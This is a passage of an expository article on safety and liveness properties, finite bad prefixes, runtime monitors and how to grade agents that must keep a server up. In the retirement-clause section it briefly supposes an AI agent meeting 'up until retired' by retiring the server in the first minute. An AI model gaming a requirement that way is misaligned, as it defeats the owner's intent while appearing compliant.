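# Finite bad prefixes of safety properties and the certification of indefinite maintenance

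## Safety properties and finite bad prefixes

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that something never happen, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track or a bank paying the same cheque twice. The term covers trivial mishaps as well as dangerous ones. A violation happens at a definite moment, so an observer who keeps watching will see it after a finite time, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. But the observer can never confirm by watching that the requirement will always be met, because a bank that has never paid a cheque twice may still do so tomorrow.

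This asymmetry matters to anyone who has to judge a system after observing it for a limited time, such as engineers testing software that has to run for years. It also matters when grading AI agents (programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks by themselves) whose task is to keep something running.

For example, a log records once a minute whether a server is up or down and whether the migration of its database to new hardware has finished. The server's owner requires that the server always be up and that the migration eventually finish.

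### Traces and temporal operators

A state consists of the facts that the log records for one minute. A trace is the infinite sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on that the running system passes through. A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace. After an hour, the observer has only a prefix of 60 states.

No server runs forever, so modelling its execution as an infinite sequence needs justification. Roşu, in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, remarks that nobody has yet seen a system with an infinite trace, but accepts infinity as a convenient abstraction. To fit terminating programs into it, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the final state forever. For a server with no planned end date, the abstraction also prevents us from mistaking the end of a log, after 60 minutes for example, for the end of the server's behaviour. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor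 (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, point out that in monitoring only the observation is finite, while the behaviour continues.

A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement. For example, "the server is always up" is the set of traces in which the server is up in every state. A system has a property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

Temporal logic is a compact notation for such sets. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, took it over from philosophical logicians who had studied tense. His complaint was that the classical work on program correctness dealt only with programs that start, compute an answer and stop. It ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". Pnueli used two operators, G and F, and "until" is now a standard companion to them:

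- G p ("always p") holds of a trace if p is true at every state.
- F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true at one state or more.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if q is true at some state and p is true at every state before that one.

The owner's two requirements are then G up and F done. Each operator can be defined from the other using negation, since F p fails exactly when G not-p holds. This form of "until" requires q to become true eventually, so a trace with p true forever and q never true fails it. The operators can also be nested, so G (down → F up) means that whenever the server is down, it later comes back up. Pnueli used a formula of this shape to say that an operating system must eventually grant every request.

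### Safety and liveness

Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs in which several processes run at once. He wrote that a safety property "states that something will not happen" and a liveness property states that "something must happen". These generalise partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (the program does stop), which Robert Floyd had proved for single-process programs in his 1967 work. Lamport later explained that he needed broader versions of both because few multiprocess algorithms are designed to terminate.

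His first worked example is a buffer with room for b messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number n of messages satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b at every step, so neither process writes into a full buffer or reads from an empty one. G up also requires a single condition to hold at every step. A safety property of this form is called an invariance property.

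Some safety properties cannot be violated by a single minute. For example, "the server never changes state" allows a trace in which the server is always up and a trace in which it is always down. A trace violates it when the server's state differs between two successive minutes.

Lamport's wording was informal. Alpern and Schneider supplied the definitions that later work builds on:

- P is a safety property if, for every trace outside P, there is a number i such that no trace with the same first i states belongs to P.
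- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

The definition of safety rests on the idea that the bad thing must be irremediable. If later good behaviour could make up for it, the requirement would not be that it *never* happen. The only other restriction on the bad thing is that there must be an identifiable point by which it has happened.

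Liveness is the opposite case, where every finite history can be extended to one that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider illustrate this with Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope." The "good thing" that a liveness property requires need not happen at a single moment. Starvation freedom requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so its good thing is an infinite collection of events.

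The owner's first requirement, G up, is a safety property. If a trace violates G up, the server is down at some minute m, and every trace that agrees with that trace through minute m contains the same outage and so also violates G up. The other requirement, F done, is a liveness property, because any finite log can be extended to satisfy it by adding a minute at which the migration has finished.

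Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Keep the server up until the migration finishes", or up U done, forbids an outage before the migration finishes and also requires it to finish. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P, which consists of every trace whose finite prefixes can all be extended to traces in P. For up U done, this adds the traces in which the server stays up forever and the migration never finishes. The liveness part consists of all traces except those added.

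The theorem is useful here because P and its safety part have exactly the same irremediable prefixes. A finite observation can therefore refute a requirement, however complicated, only by refuting its safety part.

### Bad and good prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, describe safety properties in terms of finite prefixes. A finite prefix is bad for a property P if none of its infinite continuations is in P, and good if all of them are. P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. The complement of a safety property is always a co-safety property.

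The bad prefixes for G up are the finite logs with at least one minute of downtime. The log "up, up, down" is bad, and so is every log that begins with it, even if ten years of unbroken service follow. Roşu makes the same point with the requirement that a number x always be positive, which stays violated after the first lapse even if x becomes positive again.

G up has no good prefixes. However long a log shows the server up, one possible continuation has it down in the next minute, so not every continuation satisfies G up. The likelihood of that outage doesn't matter, because the definition covers all sequences of states, including ones this server could never produce. A clean ten-year log may therefore be excellent evidence that the server will be up tomorrow without being a good prefix.

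The reverse holds for F done. Once the migration has finished, the observer has seen a good prefix and can stop watching. There are no bad prefixes, since even someone who has waited a year has no proof that the migration won't finish next week.

| Requirement | Finite log that confirms it | Finite log that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| G up | None | Any log with an outage |
| F done | Any log in which the migration finishes | None |
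| up U done | The migration finishes with no earlier outage | An outage comes while the migration is unfinished |
| G (down → F up) | None | None |

No finite log can confirm or refute the requirement in the bottom row, that every outage eventually end, because after any log the server might stay up forever or go down for good. Amjad and colleagues consider the parallel case of requests and acknowledgements and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it.

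It also shows that liveness is the wrong contrast to safety when the issue is confirmation. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, but the definition does not guarantee that it has good ones. F done has good prefixes because it is also a co-safety property. Amjad and colleagues note that co-safety could itself formalize Lamport's "something must happen".

A finished migration confirms F done for that run, but not that the migration script finishes every time somebody starts it. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) treats this problem for whole systems, which can behave differently from one run to the next, and considers a tester who inspects finite prefixes of finitely many runs. The temporal properties that such a tester can refute are exactly the safety properties, and the only ones the tester can verify are trivial. For example, one outage is enough to refute "always up" for both the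 run and the system.

Philosophers of science knew about this asymmetry well before computer scientists had a notation for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard examples. Nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, but one black swan would refute it. Nobody can show that "unicorns exist" is false, because failing to find one here doesn't rule out one elsewhere. G up is a universal statement about minutes, like the claim about swans, and F done is an existential one, like the claim about unicorns.

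Recent theory treats finite bad prefixes and the certification of indefinite maintenance as one subject. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) describes properties as hypotheses that an idealised monitor can or cannot reject after finitely many observations. In an example from *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), an observer can verify that an unknown computer program will halt, but not that it never will.

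The 2017 work also describes a weaker kind of success, in which an observer asserts "always up" from the first minute and withdraws the claim only if an outage occurs. If the server stays up forever, the observer is right all along. But the log can never rule out a later outage, so the claim always goes beyond the evidence.

### Achievement goals, maintenance goals and the bounded episode

Designers of software agents call the two kinds of requirement achievement goals, which are states the agent should bring about, and maintenance goals, which are states it should preserve. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, write them as F p and G p.

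They also argue that practical tasks often mix achievement and maintenance goals. An agent booking a meeting has to schedule it and then, because diaries can change, keep the participants available until it takes place. The meeting is the release condition for the maintenance goal. Their framework also allows maintenance goals with no release condition, which the agent has to uphold indefinitely.

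In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) say that a maintenance goal is never complete in the way an achievement goal can be, and stops only when it no longer matters. Their example is a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more while it explores a rock and then a canyon. The battery goal lapses once the rover has explored both. After the rover explores the rock but before it explores the canyon, their method puts the goal at 50% complete. This figure estimates how much of the rover's duty to maintain its battery level is over, and is not evidence that the battery will last through the canyon.

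The same paper separates proactive maintenance, in which the agent acts to prevent a lapse, from reactive maintenance, in which it restores the condition after one. Reactive maintenance is harder to grade than it looks. A finite log can refute "always up" by showing one outage, but the natural way to relax that requirement is "every outage eventually ends", which is the requirement in the table that no finite log can confirm or refute. If the requirement also sets a deadline for the repair, a finite log can refute it by showing a missed deadline.

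Tests of AI agents are commonly bounded episodes, meaning single runs with a fixed start, a limited budget of time or steps, and a definite end. A human or automatic grader then judges what happened. This format suits achievement goals such as completing the migration, because the grader can check whether it has finished. An unfinished migration does not strictly refute F done, which sets no deadline, but whoever set the task meant the migration to finish within the budget, and a finite run can show whether a requirement with a time limit was met.

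Suppose an agent must keep a server up indefinitely, and a grader has the log of an eight-hour episode, with 480 entries. If any entry is "down", the log is a bad prefix and the grader can fail the agent permanently. If all 480 are "up", the log is neither a good nor a bad prefix, and the same would be true of a longer clean log. The grader can't justify a pass, because the server could still go down later, or a fail, because no violation has occurred. "Undecided" is accurate, but every agent with a clean log would get that verdict, so it wouldn't distinguish careful agents from lucky ones.

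## What a monitor can conclude while the system runs

The verdict "undecided" for an eight-hour log with no outage comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems by observing them as they run. Its basic tool is the monitor, a program that reads a trace state by state and reports true, false or undecided after each state. A monitor needs only the trace, so engineers can use one without seeing the system's code.

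### The three-valued logic LTL3

Most monitors check formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G, F and U. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor only ever has a prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this mismatch in a logic called LTL3. It has the same formulas as LTL and gives each of them a verdict on a finite prefix u:

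- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it
- undecided, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't

A monitor for LTL3 therefore reports true on exactly the good prefixes and false on exactly the bad ones.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a logic with only two verdicts gives misleading results. Their example is a program that must not perform a certain action until it has called its initialisation function. Performing the action first violates the requirement permanently, while calling the function first satisfies it permanently. Until one of these happens, a two-valued monitor has to give a verdict that the run so far doesn't justify.

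*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) proposes two maxims for monitors, impartiality and anticipation. An impartial monitor does not return true or false while some continuation of the run could still contradict that verdict. Anticipation means returning the verdict as soon as all continuations would lead to it. No two-valued logic can be impartial, but LTL3 satisfies both maxims.

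### A monitor for "always up"

A monitor for G up never returns the verdict "true", because G up has no good prefixes. A log that contains an outage is already a bad prefix, and any log without one, even the empty log, can continue with "down".

A clean log is not bad either, so the correct verdict is "undecided" on every clean log and "false" on every other log, and a machine with two states can deliver it:

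- The machine starts in the state Clean, where its verdict is "undecided". It stays there when it reads "up" and moves to Broken when it reads "down".
- In the state Broken its verdict is "false", and it stays there whatever it reads.

| Minute | Log entry | State of the monitor | Verdict on G up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | Clean | Undecided |
| 1 | up | Clean | Undecided |
| 2 | up | Clean | Undecided |
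| 3 | down | Broken | False |
| 4 | up | Broken | False |

The machine stores only whether there has been an outage, so it is in the same state after ten years of "up" as after one minute. It doesn't count minutes without an outage, because the count would never change the verdict.

The proof requires that "down" always be a possible next entry. LTL3 guarantees this by considering every sequence of states, but a monitor that also uses a model of the system can sometimes report true.

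Bauer et al., in *RV for LTL and TLTL*, the journal version of the 2007 report, show how to build a monitor from any LTL formula:

1. Build a Büchi automaton for the formula. This is a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts exactly those that satisfy the formula.
2. Mark the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite trace. A finite log has a satisfying continuation exactly when it can lead the automaton to a marked state.
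3. Do the same for the negation of the formula, which shows whether the log has a violating continuation.
4. Report false if the log has no satisfying continuation, true if it has no violating one, and undecided if it has both.
5. Merge the two automata into one deterministic machine with as few states as possible.

The negation of G up means that the server is down at some point. Every finite log has a continuation in which that happens, so the test for "true" in step 4 never succeeds.

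In the worst case, the number of states in the finished machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The implementation by Bauer et al. avoids the second exponential by skipping the merger. Instead, it tracks the states that each automaton could be in and updates that list as new entries arrive.

In the example run, the verdict is still "false" after the server comes back in minute 4. For every formula, a verdict of "true" or "false" never changes once reached. Suppose every continuation of the log u satisfies a formula, and the observer then sees further entries v. Any continuation of uv is also a continuation of u, so it satisfies the formula too. The same argument works for "false".

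*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) sets out two postulates about monitors, that a verdict must be based on a finite prefix and that it must be irrevocable. An ordinary finite automaton does not satisfy the second, because it can accept a log and then reject an extension of it.

Because a verdict is irrevocable, an observer can switch the monitor off after receiving one. "Undecided" can still change, so a monitor for G up has to keep running until the first outage or, if there is none, for as long as the server runs.

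### Monitorability

Researchers call a property monitorable if it is worth running a monitor for it, but they disagree about what that requires. Under a widely cited definition from Pnueli and Zaks (2006), a property is monitorable after a prefix s if some finite extension of s is good or bad, so that a verdict is still possible.

Aceto and colleagues point out that this definition applies to a property only together with a prefix. Later authors have extended it to whole properties in two ways. The stricter, more common reading requires that a verdict still be possible after every prefix. The looser reading requires this after at least one prefix, and Aceto and colleagues think it is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended.

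The requirement "either the server stays up until the migration finishes, or it is up infinitely often" is monitorable on the looser reading but not on the stricter one. If the migration finishes with no earlier outage, the monitor reports true. But if there is an outage while the migration is unfinished, the requirement holds only if the server is up infinitely often, which no finite log can prove or rule out.

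This literature calls a prefix "ugly" if no verdict can follow it. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) propose monitors that stop when they detect an ugly prefix. They intend these monitors for machines with little spare memory, such as a rover that inspects a nuclear facility.

Every safety property is monitorable, even under the stricter reading. Let P be a safety property and s any prefix. If some continuation of s violates P, that violating trace has a bad prefix, so either s is already bad or watching longer could produce the verdict "false". If no continuation of s violates P, s is a good prefix and the verdict is already "true".

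Some continuation always violates G up, so a monitor can never give the verdict "true". G up is still monitorable because an outage is always possible and the monitor would detect it. Some safety properties can receive the verdict "true", such as "the server is up throughout the first hour", but a property can be monitorable without allowing that verdict. Havelund and Peled (2023) observe in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* that people who build monitors commonly focus on safety properties, because a monitor can always detect their violation in finite time.

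Some properties are monitorable even though they are neither safety nor co-safety properties. An example is "either the migration finishes or the server is always up." It is not a safety property, because no finite log can refute it, even if the server has gone down. It is not a co-safety property either, because it holds if the server stays up forever and the migration never finishes, but no finite log of that run confirms it. It is still monitorable on the stricter reading, because the migration could always finish later, which would confirm the property.

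Amjad and colleagues define a stricter standard, strong monitorability, under which every trace must lead to a verdict after finitely many steps. They prove that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety properties. G up fails this standard because the traces that satisfy it, those on which the server stays up forever, never lead to a verdict. Every trace on which the server fails does eventually lead to one.

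A monitor can never confirm or refute "the server is up infinitely often", written GF up. Because the server is either up or down in each minute, this requirement is equivalent to "every outage eventually ends", which no finite log can settle. The smallest monitor for it therefore has a single state with the verdict "undecided". On a log with no outages, the monitors for G up and GF up both report "undecided", but only the monitor for G up can later change its verdict. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, accordingly lists G p as monitorable and GF p as not monitorable.

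### Definitive prefixes and machine-checked proofs

In LTL3, the verdict on a compound formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first log entry, "the server is up at some point" and "the server is down at some point" are both undecided, but "the server is up at some point or down at some point" is already true because the server must be either up or down in the first minute. "The server is down at some point or the migration finishes at some point" also combines two undecided formulas, but it is still undecided. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 cannot be defined by working up from the parts of a formula.

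*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives each formula two sets of traces, those that confirm it and those that refute it, instead of a single verdict. Each set contains infinite traces and their definitive prefixes, which are the finite prefixes whose infinite continuations all belong to the set.

The confirming set for two formulas joined by "or" is the union of their confirming sets, plus every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. In the example of a server that is up or down at some point, this adds the empty log, which is in neither formula's confirming set. The confirming set for G up contains infinite traces but no finite prefixes.

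The infinite traces in such a set determine which finite prefixes belong to it. LTL3 is therefore ordinary LTL presented differently, and "undecided" means only that the log is in neither set, not that there is a third kind of truth.

The same work covers formula progression, a monitoring method that rewrites the formula after each log entry to express what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A "down" entry turns G up into "false", while an "up" entry leaves it unchanged, so after ten years without a "down" entry the server has the same obligation as on the first day. Earlier researchers had stated without proof that progression gives the verdicts of LTL3. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor proved that it does, provided that the method recognises every formula that has become trivially true or trivially false.

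In an August 2026 paper, Amjad and colleagues extend this theory to monitorability. They prove that every safety property is monitorable and order the competing definitions of monitorability by strictness. They wrote the definitions and proofs in more than 2,900 lines for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof.

Machine checking is worth the effort here because published claims about monitorability have contained errors. The researchers who proposed one earlier definition said that it covered exactly the safety and co-safety properties. Aceto and colleagues found that it also admits "success occurs infinitely often", which is neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

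### What "presumably true" asserts

Requirements that never get a verdict, such as the promise that every request will eventually be acknowledged, are common in practice. To tell system owners something more useful, Bauer and colleagues split "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false".

Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, keeps the verdicts "true" and "false" from LTL3. Where LTL3 is undecided, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the run had ended with the latest log entry. On that assumption, G up holds if every entry so far is "up", and F done holds only if the migration has already finished. The example run then gets these verdicts:

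| Log so far | G up | GF up |
|---|---|---|
| up | Presumably true | Presumably true |
| up, up | Presumably true | Presumably true |
| up, up, down | False | Presumably false |
| up, up, down, up | False | Presumably true |

For G up, the new label adds no information. Every clean log gets "presumably true" and every other log gets "false", so "presumably true" means the same as "undecided", namely that the server has not been down so far. Bauer and colleagues use "probably" when they explain the idea behind their labels, but the definition contains no probabilities, and a clean log of one minute gets the same label as a clean log of ten years.

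For GF up, the label depends only on the last entry in the log. A server that was down for 479 minutes and came up in the 480th gets "presumably true", while one that was up for 479 minutes and went down in the 480th gets "presumably false". Amjad and colleagues make this objection with the example of a light that flashes on and off, where the label for "the light is on infinitely often" depends on when the observer stops watching.

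A monitor can later revoke either "presumably" label, but not true or false. Aceto and colleagues describe a similar scheme that uses "currently yes" and "currently no", which are more accurate names. They also note that every property is monitorable if runs are finite and the monitor can see where they end. RV-LTL makes that assumption even when the server is still running.

### Faults that the observer cannot see

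The proofs about G up assume that the log shows every outage, but a real log may miss some. If it has one entry a minute, a 20-second outage can fall between two entries and go unrecorded. The owner would regard this as a failure of the server, but no monitor that reads only the log can report it. A finite observation can refute a safety property only if the violation changes what the observer sees.

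Bollig analyses this problem with an observer who sees only some of the facts in each state but knows which traces the system can produce. The observer can conclude that a fault has occurred only if every possible trace that matches the observations contains one.

In the main example, the observer can see a normal signal and an alarm but not the fault. Bollig compares four systems. Each can run forever without a fault, showing the normal signal at every step, or have a single fault at any moment. They differ in what the observer sees from the fault onwards.

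| What the observer sees from the fault onwards | When the observer can know of the fault |
|---|---|
| The normal signal for two steps, then the alarm forever | Two steps after the fault |
| The normal signal forever | Never |
| No signal at the step of the fault, then the normal signal forever | At once |
| The normal signal for any finite number of steps, then the alarm forever | Eventually, with no upper limit on the delay |

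"No fault ever occurs" is a safety property, so any faulty run has a bad prefix. But if the normal signal continues forever despite the fault, the observer can't tell that prefix from a harmless one, and the verdict stays "undecided" even though the violation has already happened. An example might be a backup job that writes empty files and reports success, on a server whose data nobody ever needs to restore.

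If somebody eventually tries to restore the data, they will discover the fault, but perhaps not for years. This corresponds to the system with an unlimited delay, in which the alarm always follows the fault, but for any deadline the observer sets, there is a run in which the alarm comes later.

Such a delay is possible only because the description of the system includes the assumption that the alarm eventually follows the fault, with no limit on how long it takes. Bollig notes that in finite-state systems without assumptions of this kind, if the observer always detects a fault eventually, it does so within some fixed number of steps.

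A fixed limit on the delay also makes a clean log more informative. Bollig proves that, for a single observer and any number of steps D, the following two statements are equivalent:

- Whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows of it within D steps.
- Whenever the system has been free of faults so far, the observer knows that it was free of them up to D steps ago.

If a monitor detects every fault within D steps and has detected none so far, then no fault occurred D or more steps ago. Conversely, if some fault could stay hidden for D steps, a fault-free run would look the same over that period, and a monitor observing that run could not rule the fault out.

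If a monitor has recorded 480 steps of the normal signal and the alarm always starts two steps after a fault, the monitor can conclude that no fault occurred in the first 478 steps. If the alarm can take any length of time to start, a fault could have occurred as early as the first step. Even with the two-step delay, the monitor can draw conclusions only about the past, so its verdict on "no fault ever occurs" remains "undecided".

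Engineers who have a finite model of the system can check a proposed limit D before the system runs. They look for two runs that produce the same observations until D steps after a fault in the first run, where the second run has had no fault by then. If no such pair exists, the limit holds. Bollig states that this check takes polynomial time.

Detecting faults and confirming their absence are no longer equivalent when several observers watch separately. In another of Bollig's examples, each fault produces a signal one step later, but the signal reaches only one of two observers, and it could be either. Whichever observer receives the signal detects the fault within a single step. But neither can ever confirm that there has been no fault, because an observer who has seen no signal can't rule out that the other has received one.

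## Rewriting "always" so that a finite run can settle it

Owners who want a verdict after a limited time can replace "the server is always up" with a requirement they can confirm from a finite log. Service contracts often use such a requirement, for example 99.9% availability over a month. Each replacement drops part of the original requirement, so owners need to know which part.

### Finitary properties

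A property is finitary if some fixed number of steps H is always enough to settle it, meaning that any two traces with the same first H states either both satisfy the property or both violate it. "The server is up in the first two minutes" is finitary, with H = 2. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) introduces this definition and proves that finitary objectives are the only LTL objectives that an algorithm can learn with a guarantee.

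Every finitary property is both a safety and a co-safety property, because every log of H entries is either good or bad. The converse holds when each log entry has only finitely many possible values. Kupferman's *Variations on Safety* explains that in this case, if every trace leads to a verdict after finitely many steps, then some upper limit on the number of steps applies to all traces. Without the restriction on values, the wait might differ from trace to trace, with no upper limit.

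The proof uses Kőnig's lemma. In the form that *Initial Algebras, Well-Founded Coalgebras, and Kőnig's Lemma* (2025) gives as the most popular, it states that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path. Let P be a property for which every trace has a good or a bad prefix:

1. Collect the undecided logs, meaning those that are neither good nor bad. If there are none, even the empty log settles P, and H = 0.
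2. Arrange them in a tree. The empty log is the root, and each log branches to those of its one-entry extensions that are still undecided. Every undecided log has a place in this tree, because verdicts are irrevocable and so all its prefixes are undecided too.
3. Each log has finitely many branches. In the server example there are at most four, since the server is up or down and the migration is finished or not.
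4. Suppose the tree were infinite. Then at least one of the root's branches would lead to infinitely many logs. Follow that branch, choose again in the same way at the next log, and continue forever. This produces an infinite path.
5. That path is a trace whose prefixes are all undecided, which contradicts the assumption about P. The tree is therefore finite.
6. If the longest log in the tree has L entries, every log with L + 1 entries is good or bad. P is finitary, with H = L + 1.

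The proof fails if an entry can take infinitely many values. Suppose the first entry can be any whole number n, and the server must be up n minutes later. Every trace gets a verdict, but no single H is large enough for every n. *On bounded specifications* (2001) notes a similar failure for properties of trees that can have infinitely many branches at one point. Server logs with a fixed format avoid the problem.

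Finitary properties can also be recognised from their monitors. Kupferman points out that the smallest machine for such a property has no loop through an undecided state, since repeating the loop would produce undecided logs of unlimited length. The monitor for G up has such a loop, because every "up" entry takes it from the state Clean back to Clean.

A requirement that is sure to get a verdict therefore does not depend on anything after step H. Two servers with the same first H entries get the same verdict, even if one fails in the next minute and never recovers. Any rewrite of "always up" must either stop covering the server after a fixed time or leave some runs without a verdict.

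### A time limit

The simplest rewrite is "the server is up for the first 30 days". At one entry a minute, that is H = 43,200 entries. The first "down" entry refutes the requirement, and 43,200 "up" entries confirm it. It can't be confirmed earlier, because an outage is still possible in the last minute.

The monitor now has to count "up" entries. It needs one undecided state for each count from 0 to 43,199 and two more for the verdicts, for a total of 43,202 states, compared with two for G up.

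The rewritten requirement does not cover anything after day 30. This doesn't matter if the server exists only for a 30-day event. But if the server has no planned end date, an operator can meet the requirement and still put off maintenance, as long as the resulting outage comes after day 30.

Repeating the test cannot establish G up, which is equivalent to an endless list of time-limited requirements (up for one day, up for two days and so on). A finite log can confirm any one of these requirements but not all of them. Engineers can extend the result from one period to all later ones by showing that each period ends in a condition that guarantees the system will stay up through the next. This proof by induction requires knowledge of how the system works.

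A time limit also relies on the log continuing. If entries stop on day 12, the monitor waits indefinitely for the 43,200th entry. Amjad and colleagues discuss theories in which a run may end at any step, so a monitor can't assume another entry will follow. In that setting, only trivial requirements, those satisfied by every run or by none, are certain to get a verdict. A grader can restore the assumption with a rule for missing entries, such as counting them as "down".

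### The end of a log and the end of a run

"Always" can also be read as "in every entry of the log", whatever the log's length. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, call the logic with this reading LTLf. It has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite traces. G up means that the server is up through the last state, and F done means that the migration finishes by then.

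LTLf suits plans and business processes, which finish, but some formulas change meaning in it. GF up, which means "up infinitely often" on an infinite trace, holds on a finite one exactly when the server is up in the last state, because there is no later state in which it could come back up. FG up, which means "from some point on the server is always up", reduces to the same condition. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that no direct nesting of "always" and "eventually" is meaningful in LTLf.

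Applying LTLf to a server that is still running treats the end of the observation as the end of the server's life. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, separate the two cases. A finite path is maximal if its last state has no successor. It is truncated if more states could follow, as when engineers stop a simulation. For truncated paths they define three views, which differ in how they treat a formula that is still in doubt when the path ends:

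| View | Treatment of doubt | G up, no outage so far | F done, migration unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Accept the formula | Holds | Holds |
| Neutral | Evaluate it as if the run had ended | Holds | Fails |
| Strong | Reject the formula | Fails | Fails |

The strong view suits a test meant to continue until the correct output appears. The weak view suits a checker that runs alongside some other test and should not report a system fault just because that test was short. RV-LTL applies the neutral view to undecided logs.

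Eisner and colleagues defend the neutral view as demanding the most one can reasonably expect of a finite path. This is a sensible policy for deciding which tests to accept, but it rewards short tests. Every prefix of a clean log is clean, so stopping the log sooner can only improve the chance of acceptance. The requirement "up for 30 days" doesn't have this weakness, because it specifies the length.

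Even in LTLf, a monitor cannot confirm G up while the server is running. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict "true" for LTLf as it does for LTL, except that the continuations are finite. Any clean log has a finite continuation that begins with "down", so the verdict is still "undecided". To confirm G up, the monitor would need information that the run is over.

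### A retirement clause

The owner can supply that information by recording the server's retirement in the log and requiring the server to be up until then. The operator U is too strict, because a server that stayed up forever and was never retired would violate up U retired. Such a server satisfies the weak version, up W retired, because p W q holds if p U q holds or if p is always true.

The requirement up W retired is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are the logs with an outage before retirement. Unlike G up, it also has good prefixes, which are the logs that reach retirement with no earlier outage.

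The requirement is still not finitary, because no verdict is possible while the server is up and in service, and that can go on forever. The owner can add a time limit, as in "until retirement or for five years, whichever is shorter". Every run then gets a verdict within five years, and a server that is still running well at that point passes.

A retirement clause does not fix how much service the verdict covers, since the server may be retired after ten years or after ten minutes. If an AI agent looks after the server and can retire it, the agent can satisfy the requirement by retiring it in the first minute. The owner should therefore decide when to retire the server.

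Hardware designers face a similar problem with resets, which interrupt whatever a circuit was doing. Eisner and colleagues handle this with an operator that cuts the path at a chosen event and evaluates the part before it under the weak view. For G up, with retirement as the event, the result is up W retired. For "every outage eventually ends", the result is more lenient than an owner might expect, because any "eventually" still open at the cut counts as satisfied. A server therefore passes even if it is still down when it retires. An owner who doesn't want servers retired during an outage has to forbid that separately.

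### Repair deadlines

The rewrites so far allow no outages during the period they cover. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, by Baral, Eiter and colleagues, considers this too strict a definition of maintenance, which normally means fixing things after they go wrong. The requirement could be relaxed to "every outage eventually ends", but no finite log can settle that. If each repair has a deadline, a finite log can refute the requirement by showing an outage that lasted past its deadline.

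Suppose every "down" entry must have an "up" entry among the next five entries. A trace violates this requirement exactly when it contains six "down" entries in a row. Kupferman calls such a property k-checkable, meaning that a trace satisfies it exactly when every stretch of k consecutive entries is of an allowed kind. Here k is 6. A monitor for a k-checkable property needs to remember only the last k entries, and several such monitors can share that memory.

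The deadline does not add any good prefixes, because the next outage may last six minutes however promptly the operators have repaired the earlier ones. To make the requirement finitary, the owner must also limit the period, for example to outages in the first 30 days. The log then has to run five minutes longer than that, to H = 43,205, because a server that is down in minute 43,200 may be repaired as late as minute 43,205.

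A repair deadline does not limit the number of outages. A server that repeatedly goes down for five minutes and comes back up for one meets every deadline, although it is available only a sixth of the time.

The deadline can also be unfair to whoever does the repairs. Baral and colleagues describe a customer service department whose goal is an empty inbox. If new requests arrive faster than a diligent agent can answer them, the inbox may never be empty. The agent then violates even the requirement "the inbox is empty infinitely often", just as an agent that does nothing would. Similarly, a cleaner isn't to blame for an untidy room if the people using it keep sending the cleaner away.

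Their alternative is k-maintainability. An agent k-maintains a condition if it can restore the condition within k steps whenever nothing outside its control interferes during those steps. Ordinary temporal formulas cannot express this, because a trace of states does not show whether the agent or its environment caused each change. Temporal logic can express it if the trace also records those causes.

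A log that records outside interference can then refute the claim that an agent keeps a server up in this sense. With k = 5, the log would have to show the server down and then still down throughout the next five undisturbed steps. No log can confirm the claim, since such an outage may still happen after the log ends. If something interferes every four steps, no log can refute the claim either, even if the server stays down forever. The owner no longer has a guarantee that the server will be up, only that the agent will bring it back up when given five undisturbed steps.

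Baral and colleagues obtain positive answers from a finite model of the system. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, and either constructs a policy that k-maintains the condition or reports that none exists. But the number of states can be very large when several variables describe each state, and in that setting the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

### Degrees of violation

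Another approach keeps the formula G up and grades how badly a run violates it. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, uses a robust version of LTL that splits "always up" into four questions: whether the server is up at every step, at all but finitely many steps, at infinitely many steps, and at least once. Their monitor answers each question with true, false or undecided.

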